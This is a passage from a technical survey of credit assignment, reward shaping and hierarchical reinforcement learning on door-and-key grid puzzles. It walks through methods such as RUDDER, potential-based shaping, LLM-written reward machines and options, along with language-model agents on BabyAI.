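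With this addition, the agent learned to take the key. The other agents, including one with the same memory but no value transport, didn't learn this reliably. The algorithm also reduced noise in the first phase, where the returns it used for learning had a variance almost 100 times smaller than that of the plain undiscounted return. In a five-phase version, the agent had to take a key, open a door to see a coloured square, and later choose the matching colour, with apples in between. Only the agent with value transport learned the whole sequence.

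The method can do harm when a task doesn't need it, because a mistaken recall gives credit to an irrelevant moment. On one ordinary memory task, the agent with value transport did slightly worse than the same agent without it. The method also doesn't replace exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent first has to find a reward by chance, it never made a recall strong enough to trigger value transport.

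### Does the key predict the reward or cause it?

Several other methods learn which earlier events predict a reward. RUDDER, by Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a network to predict an episode's final return from what has happened so far, and gives the agent a reward equal to any change in the prediction. If taking the key raises the predicted return from 2 to 9, the agent immediately receives 7 points. This is called *return decomposition* because it divides one late return into many earlier rewards.

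*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) instead predicts each reward from the current state and a sum over earlier states:

reward at time t ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × Σ c(sₖ), for all k < t

In this equation, b is the part of the reward predicted from the current state, c is the contribution of each earlier state, and g sets how much those contributions count now. In Key-to-Door, taking the key should get a high c, which the agent can use as a reward at that moment. In the paper's test on the Atari game *Skiing*, where the penalty for all missed gates comes at the end, the agent solved the game in under 1.5 billion steps. It learned only from these synthetic rewards and ignored the game's own.

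But a good predictor isn't necessarily a cause. If an agent always turns left just before it takes the key, turning left also predicts that the door will open, even if the turn made no difference. Counterfactual methods are designed to avoid crediting such actions by estimating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses later events to estimate how much of the return was due to luck, such as unusually valuable apples, and subtracts that part. The estimate must not contain information about the action being judged, or subtracting it would also remove that action's effect. The paper compares two versions of Key-to-Door. In the first, each apple and the door are worth 1 point, so a skilled apple collector gets nearly the same apple score every time. In the second, a skilled collector's score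 varies widely, and agents trained with the method still learned to open the door.

Li and colleagues replay an episode with some actions replaced, keeping chance events the same wherever the replay matches the original. They then divide the change in return among the actions using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each action's share is the amount that replacing it lowers the return, averaged over every order in which the actions could be replaced. Suppose success requires both picking up the key and toggling the door, and the replacement actions never do either. Replacing either action first loses the whole reward, and replacing the other afterwards loses nothing more. Each is replaced before the other in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

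They calculated these values for a 13-step solution to the 5×5 DoorKey. Picking up the key got about as much credit as toggling the door five steps later, although neither gave an immediate reward. When the replacement actions were random, almost every other step up to the door got about as much credit too, because a random agent is unlikely to get any of them right. When the replacements came from a policy that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because that policy would have taken them anyway. How much the key mattered therefore depends on what the agent would otherwise have done.

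This DoorKey experiment only analyses a finished solution, so it doesn't show that the method helps an agent learn the task. On the chain task, the full method kept working beyond ten positions, although it weakened on the longest chains. It needed fewer episodes than the alternatives but more simulation in total, because each episode required 16 simulated replays. Its advantage on noisy tasks may not carry over to DoorKey, because DoorKey's rules are deterministic and, in another test, several older methods did as well or better when there was no noise.

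A learned model can replace the simulator as the source of alternative outcomes. *Look Back* (2026) modifies RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of several others, by replacing some of the real attempts with ones generated by the model. In experiments on a one-dimensional Key-to-Door task and a task with several overlapping delays, RLOO scored 93.6% with the model and 82.0% without it.

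### Paying for the key

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by rewarding the agent for taking the key. This is an example of *reward shaping*, or adding rewards for progress towards the goal. It helps with exploration as well as credit assignment. In the second section's made-up example, the chances of getting the key, opening the door and reaching the goal were one in 5, one in 50 and one in 4, so the first reward took about 1,000 episodes. If every stage has its own reward and the agent masters each one before the next, it needs about 5 + 50 + 4 = 59 episodes to see each reward once.

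Laidlaw and colleagues tested three kinds of reward shaping on tasks in BRIDGE, their dataset of fully mapped environments: extra rewards for getting closer to the goal, for opening doors and for picking up objects. The effective horizon predicted how shaping would affect learning, because it depends on the returns of random play, which the extra rewards change. A bound based only on the number of states, actions and steps can't predict this, since shaping doesn't change any of them.

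The agent may learn to collect the extra rewards instead of finishing the task. Suppose every pick-up gives a reward of 0.2. In the 6×6 example, the agent can take the key at step 4, drop it, take it again, and continue until the limit of 360 steps. Its 179 pick-ups would total 35.8 points, while reaching the goal gives at most 0.96. A discount factor of 0.99 doesn't fix this, because the loop is still worth about 10 points from the first pick-up. The best policy under this reward is therefore to pick up and drop the key for nearly the whole episode.

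### Why potential-based shaping removes the loop

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential Φ is 0.2 when the agent holds the key and 0 when it doesn't, with γ at 0.99. Picking up the key gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198, and dropping it gives 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. If the agent drops the key one step after picking it up, the second reward is discounted to −0.198, so the two rewards add up to zero. Holding the key for longer doesn't help, because each step with it gives −0.002.

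The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Adding up the discounted extra rewards from the start to step T gives

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the shaping rewards are summed over an episode, every potential between the first and last cancels out. If the designer sets the potential to zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so the shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best. Without the zero at the end, an agent that ran out of time holding the key would keep part of the bonus.

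An agent that judged its actions only by complete returns would therefore gain nothing from this kind of shaping. PPO and DQN can gain from it because they also learn from short stretches of an episode, in which the shaping rewards the agent as soon as it picks up the key.

Potential-based shaping prevents the extra rewards from changing the best policy, but a bad potential can still slow learning by leading the agent in the wrong direction. The ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, but a designer would need to have solved the task already to write it down. With that potential, every correct move would have a total reward of zero and every mistake a negative one, so the agent could learn each move separately.

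Many designers use fixed bonuses anyway. The DenseDoorKey environment in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also adds 0.01 for each square the agent moves closer to the next subgoal and subtracts 0.01 for each square it moves away. The paper's list of actions leaves out drop, so the agent can't earn the key bonus repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again. The agent can also unlock the door only once.

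Extra rewards also make scores harder to interpret. In this paper, DQN scored 0 after 1,000 learning steps on an 8×8 grid. A variant that chooses less greedily scored 0.74, and 1.02 when a solver identified promising states to learn from. An agent that opened the door every time but never reached the goal would score about 0.6, so these averages don't show the share of successful episodes.

### Reward machines

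A *reward machine* is a small automaton that tracks which subgoal is due and rewards the agent for completing it. It has a few internal states and rules for moving between them when certain events happen. Creus Castanver and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, write one for DoorKey. The agent receives the machine's rewards in addition to the environment's own.

| Subgoal due | Event | Next subgoal | Extra reward |
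| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| get the key | agent holds a key | open the door | +0.2 |
| open the door | door is open | reach the goal | +0.3 |
| open the door | agent no longer holds a key | get the key | −0.2 |
| reach the goal | agent stands on the goal | none | +1 |

The penalty for losing the key cancels the reward for taking it. Once the door is open, taking or dropping the key has no effect on the reward.

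Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that a reward machine preserves the best policy if no loop has a positive total and the final reward is larger than anything the agent can collect without finishing. Without discounting, their DoorKey loop totals zero because a reward of 0.2 is followed by a penalty of 0.2. With γ at 0.99, the penalty comes one step later and counts for only 0.198, so the agent gains 0.002 per loop. This is harmless here because the agent loses more by delaying the goal than it gains from repeating the loop. A penalty of 0.2/0.99, or about 0.202, would remove the gain.

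Each of the machine's internal states also has a short written description of what to do next, such as an instruction to pick up the key. The agent receives a numerical encoding of this description along with its view of the grid, so it doesn't have to remember which subgoals it has completed.

On DoorKey, DQN with these machines did better than both plain DQN and DQN with a curiosity bonus at every grid size, and its performance levelled off after about 300,000 steps. On UnlockToUnlock, the agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards, and its success rate rose sharply once it could complete the whole sequence of subgoals.

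### Can language models write the rewards?

In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' system, one copy of the language model proposes a reward machine and another criticises it over several rounds. The model also writes a short program to detect each event. For DoorKey, this worked without human help. For UnlockPickup, a person had to point out that the agent could drop the key, which the model had not accounted for. For KeyCorridor, the model's first machine gave too few rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. In some robot-arm tasks, the agent learned to grasp an object without moving it to its destination until a person adjusted the rewards.

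The researchers also tried a simpler use of AI, rewarding the agent according to how closely the picture of the grid matched a written description of success. They measured the match with CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The agent made no progress on any task they tried, probably because CLIP is poor at recognizing positions in such abstract pictures.

*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* adds an automatic check. ChatGPT-5 divides the task into subtasks and writes two tests for each, one for whether the subtask is complete and one for whether the agent is near the relevant object. A logic solver then searches for sequences of moves that break the rules, such as finishing the task without ever completing one of the subtasks. Any sequence it finds goes back to the language model as a counterexample, and the model revises the test. The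 finished structure rewards the agent for progress. If the agent undoes that progress, the structure penalises it and returns to the earlier subtask.

It also blocks actions that seem irrelevant. For example, near a door it has to open, the agent can only turn or toggle. In the hardest group of tasks, agents trained this way succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, compared with at most 70% for the baselines. Agents with the rewards but no blocked actions did worse than the full method, so part of the improvement came from having fewer actions to try.

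In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using a language model's ratings as the potential Φ. The model rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal g, and the extra reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). They claim that this preserves the best policy no matter how wrong the ratings are.

The proof has a gap, because the terms cancel only while the subgoal stays the same. When the agent picks up the key, its rating for "pick up the key" may be close to 1, while its rating for the next subgoal, "open the door", may be close to 0. The formula never subtracts the difference, so the agent keeps almost a full point. If it drops the key and the language model's next subgoal is to pick it up again, the agent can earn the point again. Using the new subgoal g′ in the first term would fix this, giving γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).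 The paper's numerical check uses a three-state task in which the subgoal never changes, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

Hounwanou and colleagues also audited the plans of Qwen-2.5, a small language model from 2024, on 20 MiniGrid tasks. On average, the plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals in a hand-written reference. They contained eight subgoals each, compared with about 3.6 in the reference, and many were small movements such as turning to face a wall. The audit counted a subgoal as covered if the plan used at least half of the subgoal's main words, with the steps in the right order, so it measured wording more than whether the plan would work. The result is weak evidence about the much stronger models now available.

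In a test on the 6×6 DoorKey, PPO succeeded in 28% of episodes and the agent with the language model's plans in 9%, but with three runs of only 30,000 steps each, the difference could be due to chance. The planning agent never advanced beyond its first subgoal, because the program that checked for completion looked for phrases such as "pick up" and the plans used different wording. The test also didn't measure the effect of shaping, which the researchers had switched off because rating the states would have required about two calls to the language model per step and weeks of computing on their hardware.

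### What the agent no longer has to discover

Subgoal rewards make door-and-key tasks easier by revealing part of the solution. An agent with only the final reward has to find out that the key matters. The DoorKey reward machine gives the agent 0.2 points the first time it touches the key, but the agent still has to learn how to reach the key, the door and the goal.

Creus Castanver and colleagues' prompt for DoorKey states that the agent must pick up the key to unlock the door and then go to the goal, so the language model doesn't discover these subgoals by trial and error either. It mainly translates the description into code.

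The rewards can reveal even more than such a description does. The KeyCorridor machine rewards the agent for standing in a purple doorway without a key, and then for getting the key. This directs the agent to a particular door, although the task is meant to test searching. The UnlockToUnlock machine checks for a yellow key, a red key and the five leftmost columns of the grid, so it works only for layouts with those colours and that arrangement of rooms.

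The programs that detect events also read the simulator's full map, including doors the agent can't see. The trained policy doesn't need that map, but it still needs the current subgoal as input, because the subgoal was part of its input during training. A comparison with plain DQN therefore measures how much the added knowledge helps, not which agent is better at working out the puzzle.

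## Does dividing the task into skills help?

A person would divide DoorKey into three jobs: get the key, open the door and go to the goal. A reward machine supplies this division from outside the agent, by rewarding the agent for each job. Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds the division into the agent. A higher level chooses a skill, such as getting the key, and a lower level chooses the turns and steps that carry it out. An agent without these levels, such as plain PPO or DQN, is called a *flat agent*.

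### What an option is

Researchers usually formalize a skill as an *option*, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. Three options are enough to solve the 6×6 layout from the first section.

| Option | Can start when | Stops when | Steps in the example |
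| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| get the key | the key is on the floor | the agent holds the key | 4 |
| open the door | the agent holds the key | the door is open | 6 |
| go to the goal | the door is open | the agent is on the goal | 5 |

Once the agent has chosen an option, it follows that option's policy until the stopping condition holds, and only then chooses again. Suppose option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′. The agent moves Q(s, o), its estimate of the return from choosing o in s, towards

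r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k × max Q(s′, o′)

where the maximum is over the options that can start in s′. This is DQN's target, except that it covers k steps instead of one.

Value therefore reaches early decisions after fewer successes. The table-based learner in the previous section needed twelve successes before any value reached the decision to pick up the key. With three working options, the first success gives value to "go to the goal", the second to "open the door" and the third to "get the key".

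### The promise in numbers

An agent with six actions can produce 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, sequences of 20 steps. If it can reach the same solution with three choices among four skills, it has only 4^3, or 64, sequences to try. The real gap is smaller, because many of the 20-step sequences solve the puzzle, but it is still very large.

This calculation assumes that the skills always work and that there are few of them. If each skill succeeds nine times out of ten, the right three choices succeed only 73% of the time. With 200 skills instead of four, there are 8 million sequences of three.

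The main drawback of dividing the task into skills is the work needed to get those skills. An agent that has never held the key can't practise a skill that ends with holding it. Either a person has to supply the right subgoals, or the agent has to discover them, which may be as hard as the original exploration problem.

### Subgoals chosen by a person

In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues supplied the subgoals for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge by writing a program that picks out objects on the screen, including the key, the doors and the ladders. A network called the meta-controller chooses one of these objects, and a second network, the controller, earns an intrinsic reward when the player's character reaches it. The meta-controller learns from the game's own score.

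The controller first practised on randomly chosen objects for 2.3 million steps, then both networks trained together for another 2 million. The agent learned to reach the easy objects first and the key later. It eventually scored about 400 points per episode (100 for the key and 300 for opening a door), while plain DQN scored 0. But the agent never had to discover that objects were worth reaching, and the experiment covered only the first room.

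Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the idea on a row of six states, where the far right end works like a key. The episode ends at the far left, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the right end and 0.01 if it hasn't. Half the time, an attempt to move right takes the agent left instead. The agent starts next to the left end, so even the best policy reaches the right end in only one episode out of five, for an average reward of about 0.21. Ordinary Q-learning settled at 0.01. An agent that could set any state as its goal averaged 0.13.

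*Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* applies hand-chosen subgoals to an 8×8 DoorKey in which the agent must find and toggle a box. The box is in the starting room in 20% of episodes and behind the door in the rest. The lower level of the hierarchy trains first, on randomly assigned subgoals such as picking up the key, and the higher level then learns to choose among them. With a limit of 64 steps, PPO and A2C reached an average reward of about 0.75, and the hierarchical agents did about the same or slightly better. The hierarchical agents had a larger advantage with a limit of 256 steps.

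The hierarchical agents learned faster and did well from the start, but they began with trained skills, and the comparison doesn't count the training those skills needed. Also, one subgoal was to toggle the box, which is the whole task. The paper acknowledges that the higher level can choose this subgoal at once and let the lower level do everything. A hierarchical agent can therefore score well without dividing the task at all.

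The same experiment shows how a skill can waste time. In one episode, the agent saw the box on its way to the key. It still fetched the key, opened the door, found nothing in the next room and went back for the box. A second version of the agent, which could change its subgoal when its view changed a lot, went straight to the box.

### Doorways and other bottlenecks

An agent can also look for subgoals in its own experience. In a building with two rooms, every route from one room to the other passes through the doorway, so the doorway is a *bottleneck*. Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto proposed in 2001 that an agent look for places that appear on its successful routes but not on its failed ones. Later methods build a graph of the states and look for the few links that join its densely connected parts.

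DoorKey suits these methods because the agent can pick up the key and unlock the door from only a few positions. The state graph therefore has bottlenecks at the points a person would choose as subgoals.

An agent has to have been on both sides of a bottleneck before it can recognise it, so it can't identify the locked door as a bottleneck until it has opened the door. These methods may therefore speed up learning after the first success, but they do little to bring about that success. If the layout changes every episode, a subgoal tied to one exact state may never come up again.

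The agent in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (2018)* looked for subgoals in its stored experience of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. It found the locations of the key and the doors, so nobody had to list these subgoals by hand, but they were still locations in one particular room.

### Skills that work in the next room

If an agent learns to get the key by going to column 3, row 5, that skill won't help in a room where the key is somewhere else. *Building Portable Options*, by Konidaris and Barto, addresses this by describing the same situation in two ways. The *problem-space* description uses features specific to one task, such as coordinates and room numbers. The *agent-space* description uses only what the agent senses, and it means the same thing in every task.

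In a lightworld, keys, locks and open doors give off light of different colours, and the agent has sensors for each colour on all four sides. An option for getting the key can use the rule "move towards the key's colour", which works wherever the key lies. The agent still uses coordinates to choose between options in a particular world. Agents that had practised in other lightworlds learned a new one faster than agents that had not.

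MiniGrid's 7×7 view is also a kind of agent-space, because a key two squares ahead looks the same in every layout. A flat PPO agent that uses this view can therefore reuse what it has learned without options. When an agent does well in a new layout, the reason may be its view rather than its skills.

Even a portable description doesn't determine how many skills the agent needs. Niekum and Barto pointed out in *Clustering via Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Portable Skill Discovery* that an agent that turns each important state into a separate subgoal may learn the same skill many times. With ten doors, it could learn ten skills for opening a door. They proposed grouping the subgoals first and learning one skill per group.

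### Learning the skills and their use together

Another approach specifies no subgoals and trains the whole hierarchy on the task's reward. Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup's *option-critic* (2017) simultaneously learns the options' policies, when each option should stop and how to choose between them. In *feudal networks*, which Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues introduced the same year, a manager sets a direction in a learned representation of the state, and a worker earns a bonus for moving in that direction.

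Agents that learn their options from reward often end up with options that are not useful skills. One option may run for the whole episode, or every option may stop after a single step, so the agent is in effect flat, with no division into skills. Maximizing reward doesn't prevent this, because a flat policy can also be optimal when the agent sees the full state. These agents also need some reward to learn from, so they struggle when rewards are sparse.

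Zhou and Yu (2020), in *Temporal-adaptive Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested several hierarchical agents on a chain of rooms in which each key opens the room containing the next key. Each key earns the agent 2 points and reaching the goal earns 10, so the reward isn't very sparse. Even so, feudal networks and A2OC, a descendant of option-critic, failed to learn a good policy with any number of keys from one to four. Plain PPO failed with three or four keys. An agent that could change skill only every ten steps did reasonably well with one key but not with more.

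Zhou and Yu's own agent performed well on all four versions. Its higher level sends the lower level a short list of numbers, h, which acts as the current skill. The lower level also outputs a gate value c between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the skill to replace at the next step:

hₜ = cₜ₋₁ × (new proposal) + (1 − cₜ₋₁) × hₜ₋₁

The agent keeps its current skill when c is close to 0 and switches when c is close to 1. Zhou and Yu suggest that A2OC failed because its stopping condition uses only the current state. An agent in a doorway can't tell from its position alone whether it is entering or leaving. Keeping part of the old skill gives the agent that information.

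### Turning novelty into subgoals

In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) use novelty to find subgoals without human help or the task's reward. They argue that most methods make subgoals too specific by requiring the agent to recreate a whole state. In the 6×6 DoorKey, "hold the key" is true for 32 combinations of position and direction, but a subgoal that copies the full image from the moment the agent picks up the key is true for only one of them.

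Their agent explores with a novelty bonus and creates an option in four steps.

1. It finds the most novel state in its latest exploration and checks that its novelty is more than one standard deviation above the running average.
2. It picks a familiar state from the same exploration for comparison.
3. It replaces each object in the novel picture with what the familiar picture shows there, and measures how much the novelty falls. If it falls by more than a set amount, the object is relevant.
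4. It creates an option that stops whenever the relevant parts of the picture match, whatever the rest looks like.

If the agent has just opened a yellow door, changing the door back to closed should remove much of the novelty, while changing a distant ball should make little difference. The new subgoal therefore depends on the door and not the ball. For Montezuma's Revenge, whose images are more complicated, a ready-made program separates the image into objects, and an approximation of the Shapley value divides the novelty among them.

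In each episode, the agent chooses a subgoal, travels to it and explores from there. It favours subgoals that it predicts will lead to more novelty or reward. One network carries out all the options and takes the current subgoal as an input.

Bagaria and colleagues compared four agents on KeyCorridor S5R3, a taxi task and Montezuma's Revenge, with five runs each. All the agents learned from images. In the taxi task, the agent must pick up a passenger on a 10×10 grid and deliver them to one of eight destinations. It is rewarded only for the delivery.

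| Agent | Chooses skills? | Novelty bonus? | What must match to reach a subgoal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2D2 | no | no | – |
| CFN | no | yes | – |
| Pixel Equality | yes | yes | the whole image |
| Abstract Subgoals | yes | yes | the relevant objects |

Abstract Subgoals, the proposed method, performed best on all three tasks. CFN beat R2D2, which shows the value of the novelty bonus. Pixel Equality beat CFN on KeyCorridor but did worse on the other two, so having skills helped only when the subgoals were suitable. Abstract Subgoals and Pixel Equality differ only in what counts as reaching a subgoal, so the gap between them measures the benefit of ignoring irrelevant parts of the image.

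Some of that gap could come from discovery, because an agent that rarely reaches its subgoals explores less and finds fewer new ones. To remove this effect, Bagaria and colleagues gave both agents the same fixed set of novel states from Montezuma's Revenge and turned off further discovery. Over four runs, Abstract Subgoals reached about 1,100 points and Pixel Equality stayed at 0. Broader subgoals therefore help the agent even when it doesn't have to discover them.

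Some of the subgoals in KeyCorridor were easy to interpret. One was to enter the locked room with the ball, wherever the key was and whether the door was still open or not. Another combined a location with an open yellow door. On Montezuma's Revenge, the number of options levelled off at around 200. Some were of little use because they depended on enemies whose movements the agent couldn't control.

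The comparison with CFN is weaker evidence for hierarchy than it seems, because the improvement may come from better exploration rather than from having skills to combine. Abstract Subgoals returns to promising places and explores from there, much as Go-Explore does, while CFN always explores from the start of the episode. The scores on Montezuma's Revenge are also modest. Most of the settings that Bagaria and colleagues tried reached over 1,000 points, compared with about 8,000 for flat PPO with RND after very long training.

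### Skills inside a sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for skills in a network that had learned to imitate expert agents. They trained it to predict the next action in recordings of those agents, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The recordings didn't state what the agents were trying to do.

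The tasks have ordered subgoals but no keys. The agent has to visit coloured squares in a particular order, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and nothing otherwise. The walls and colours move each time. One version uses a simple grid and the other a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant".

| | Grid | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 7×7 | 4×4 |
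| Colours | 8 | 4 |
| Actions | four moves | forces on eight joints |
| Step limit | 100 | 500 |
| Recorded tasks | three pairs of colours | three colours |
| Test task | six pairs of colours | four colours |

In the grid, the colours always come in the same four pairs, and each pair counts as one subgoal. The test sequences are longer than any in the recordings, and every move from one subgoal to the next is new. For example, the test begins with a move from colour 0 straight to colour 1, which no recorded ant makes.

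Kobayashi and colleagues first checked whether the network represented the expert's current subgoal by training a simple classifier to identify the subgoal from the network's internal activity. In the grid, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% halfway through the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among four subgoals. The network had therefore learned something about subgoals, although it was trained only to predict the next step.

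They then froze the network and added a second one, the *metacontroller*. It reads the first network's activity, produces a short list of numbers, or code, and uses the code to change that activity. A gate β decides when to replace the code:

zₜ = βₜ × (new code) + (1 − βₜ) × zₜ₋₁

This is nearly the same rule as Zhou and Yu's, but here the gate learns from recordings instead of rewards. During training, the metacontroller received the whole recording, including later steps, which helped it infer where the expert was heading. Without any labels, the gate learned to stay closed for long stretches and to open when the expert moved on to a new subgoal.

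Each code therefore works like an option. To test this, the researchers took codes that had been active when the ant reached a certain colour and switched them on in new situations. The ant's rate of reaching the intended colour rose from 23% to 36%, and from 10% to 24% for the move from colour 0 to colour 1. The codes clearly influence the ant's behaviour, but they are far from reliable.

The last step was reinforcement learning on the test task. A new policy chose codes instead of actions, and each code stayed in force until the gate opened. Kobayashi and colleagues call this *internal RL*. It reached a high success rate in both worlds, whereas four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

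- ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions, starting from the same trained network
- CompILE, an earlier method that divides recordings into skills
- a metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every step
- a metacontroller that trained together with the main network instead of controlling a frozen one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the imitating network completed the test sequence by chance only about once in a million episodes. An agent choosing at random among four perfect skills would get all six choices right once in 4,096 (4^6) episodes.

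The agent that chose a new code at every step failed for a different reason. It started with a fairly high success rate but couldn't improve on it. The learning algorithm credits every decision in an episode equally, based on whether the episode succeeded. Most of that credit is noise when an episode has dozens of decisions, but it is much more informative when there are only about six. So in this experiment, long-lasting skills helped with credit assignment as well as exploration.

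The result depends heavily on the recordings. The experts had already learned how to reach each colour, and the metacontroller worked better when it trained on cleaner recordings. A comparable DoorKey agent would first train on thousands of recordings of keys opening doors. The test also used only one sequence in each world, and both worlds were designed so that the solution consisted of reusable parts.

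### Do these tasks need a hierarchy?

Agents without a hierarchy of skills can solve some door-and-key puzzles, even though researchers often call these tasks hierarchical. The flat method NovelD solved every KeyCorridor size and the full ObstructedMaze using a novelty bonus and visit counts from the simulator. A flat DQN agent solved UnlockToUnlock with subgoal rewards from a reward machine. The agent received the current subgoal as an input but never chose a subgoal itself.

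In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested where the benefit of hierarchy comes from. They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress. In the best hierarchical agent, the higher level set a new target position every ten steps.

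The hierarchy might help by collecting better experience, because heading for a target takes the robot further than random movements do. Or it might help by learning more from the same experience, because choosing a target is easier than choosing forces for each joint.

To separate the two, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent on batches that drew 70% of their data from its own experience and 30% from the hierarchical agent's. The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on three tasks and slightly worse on the simple maze, as long as it learned from the rewards of several steps at a time. Flat agents that learned the same way but only from their own experience failed, so most of the benefit came from better experience.

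The researchers then built two flat methods that explore in a similar way. One switches between an agent that seeks the reward and an agent that walks to random positions. The other trains five reward-seeking agents and hands control to a random one every few steps. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. They failed on different tasks, so for each task at least one flat method did as well as the hierarchical agent.

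*Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (2017)* provides a similar result on Montezuma's Revenge. The higher level of its agent chose which part of the image, or which learned feature, the lower level should try to change. In a later note, the researchers reported that a flat agent did as well when it received a similar extra reward, and concluded that the higher level's decisions had contributed little.

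These results don't prove that hierarchy is useless. Nachum and colleagues tested a limited set of designs on robots that never needed a key, and gave the agents useful coordinates for setting targets. Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment is a partial counterexample, because two agents both had good early success rates but differed in whether they could learn from those successes. Still, when a hierarchical agent beats a flat one on a single level, better exploration is the first explanation to rule out.

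### Where skills should pay off

A common reply is that skills should be judged on later tasks, not on the first solution. An agent needs to open only one door to solve a DoorKey grid, so it gains little from a separate door-opening skill. If it then faces KeyCorridor, BlockedUnlockPickup and UnlockToUnlock, it can reuse the skill in each. Nachum and colleagues name transfer as a possible benefit that they didn't measure.

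Learning the skills also takes training steps, which comparisons that start with trained skills leave out. If the skills take C steps to learn and save S steps on each new task, they reduce the total number of steps only when used on more than C/S tasks. For example, skills that take 3 million steps to learn and save 500,000 steps per task break even after six tasks.

Flat agents can also transfer what they have learned. Practice on one BabyAI level roughly halved the number of demonstrations an ordinary network needed to learn another. A fair test would therefore give the flat agent the same earlier practice and the same kind of view, and compare how much experience each agent needs for the second task. Kobayashi and colleagues come close to this, since their flat agent starts from the same trained network. The lightworld experiments show that practice with portable options helps, but a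 modern version would also need this comparison with a flat agent.

New layouts of a familiar puzzle are a weak test of whether an agent reuses skills, because a flat policy can solve them too. A stronger test would freeze the skills and change the order the agent needs them in. For example, an agent trained on Unlock and on moving balls out of the way could be tested on BlockedUnlockPickup, where it must move a ball before it can use the key. If the agent learns only to choose among its frozen skills and still solves the task quickly, it must be reusing them.

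Researchers should also be able to identify and control the skills. If one code corresponds to "get the key", switching it on in a new room should send the agent to the key, and switching it off should stop the agent from fetching it. The ant's improvement from 23% to 36% is a modest result of this kind. James, Rosman and Konidaris go further in *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*. Their agent learns symbols, described from its own point of view, for the conditions and effects of its skills. It then only needs to connect these symbols to each new task, which takes fewer samples than learning a description from scratch.

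The simplest way to check whether the hierarchy helps is to replace the higher level's choices with random or fixed ones. If the score hardly changes, the hierarchy isn't contributing to the solution. This could happen with an agent whose "toggle the box" skill already solves the whole puzzle.

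## Can language models solve these tasks without training on them?

A language model has learned from text that keys open doors, so it doesn't need a lucky success to find out that the key matters. This mostly removes the main obstacle for PPO and DQN, which is getting a first reward through random exploration. Some prompts also state the rule. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, tells the model to pick up the key before trying to open the door.

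The model still has to read the grid, remember what it has seen, search rooms that are out of view and carry out a long series of moves. In one run in *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed-2.1-Pro solved a version of UnlockPickup in 17 steps. It fetched a green key, opened the green door, dropped the key and picked up the box in the next room. Before the last move, it wrote that the door was open, its hands were empty and the box was directly ahead. PPO needed 179,000 steps to learn a single layout of the shorter task Unlock. But Seed-2.1-Pro had an example game to learn from, in which toggling opened the door. The paper also presents this run as a success case, so the run doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

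### BabyAI in words

In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six games, including BabyAI. The BabyAI part has five tasks: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, put one object next to another, and pick up one object before going to another. A program translates the agent's view into sentences such as "You see a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward" (an example from Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, also titled *BALROG*). The model answers with an action in words, and each episode scores either 0 or 100.

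GPT-4o averaged 77.6% on these tasks in 2024. By August 2026, they were too easy to distinguish good agents from one another. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) tests its method only on the last of the five tasks, because a standard agent that writes down its reasoning before each action already scored near the maximum on the other four.

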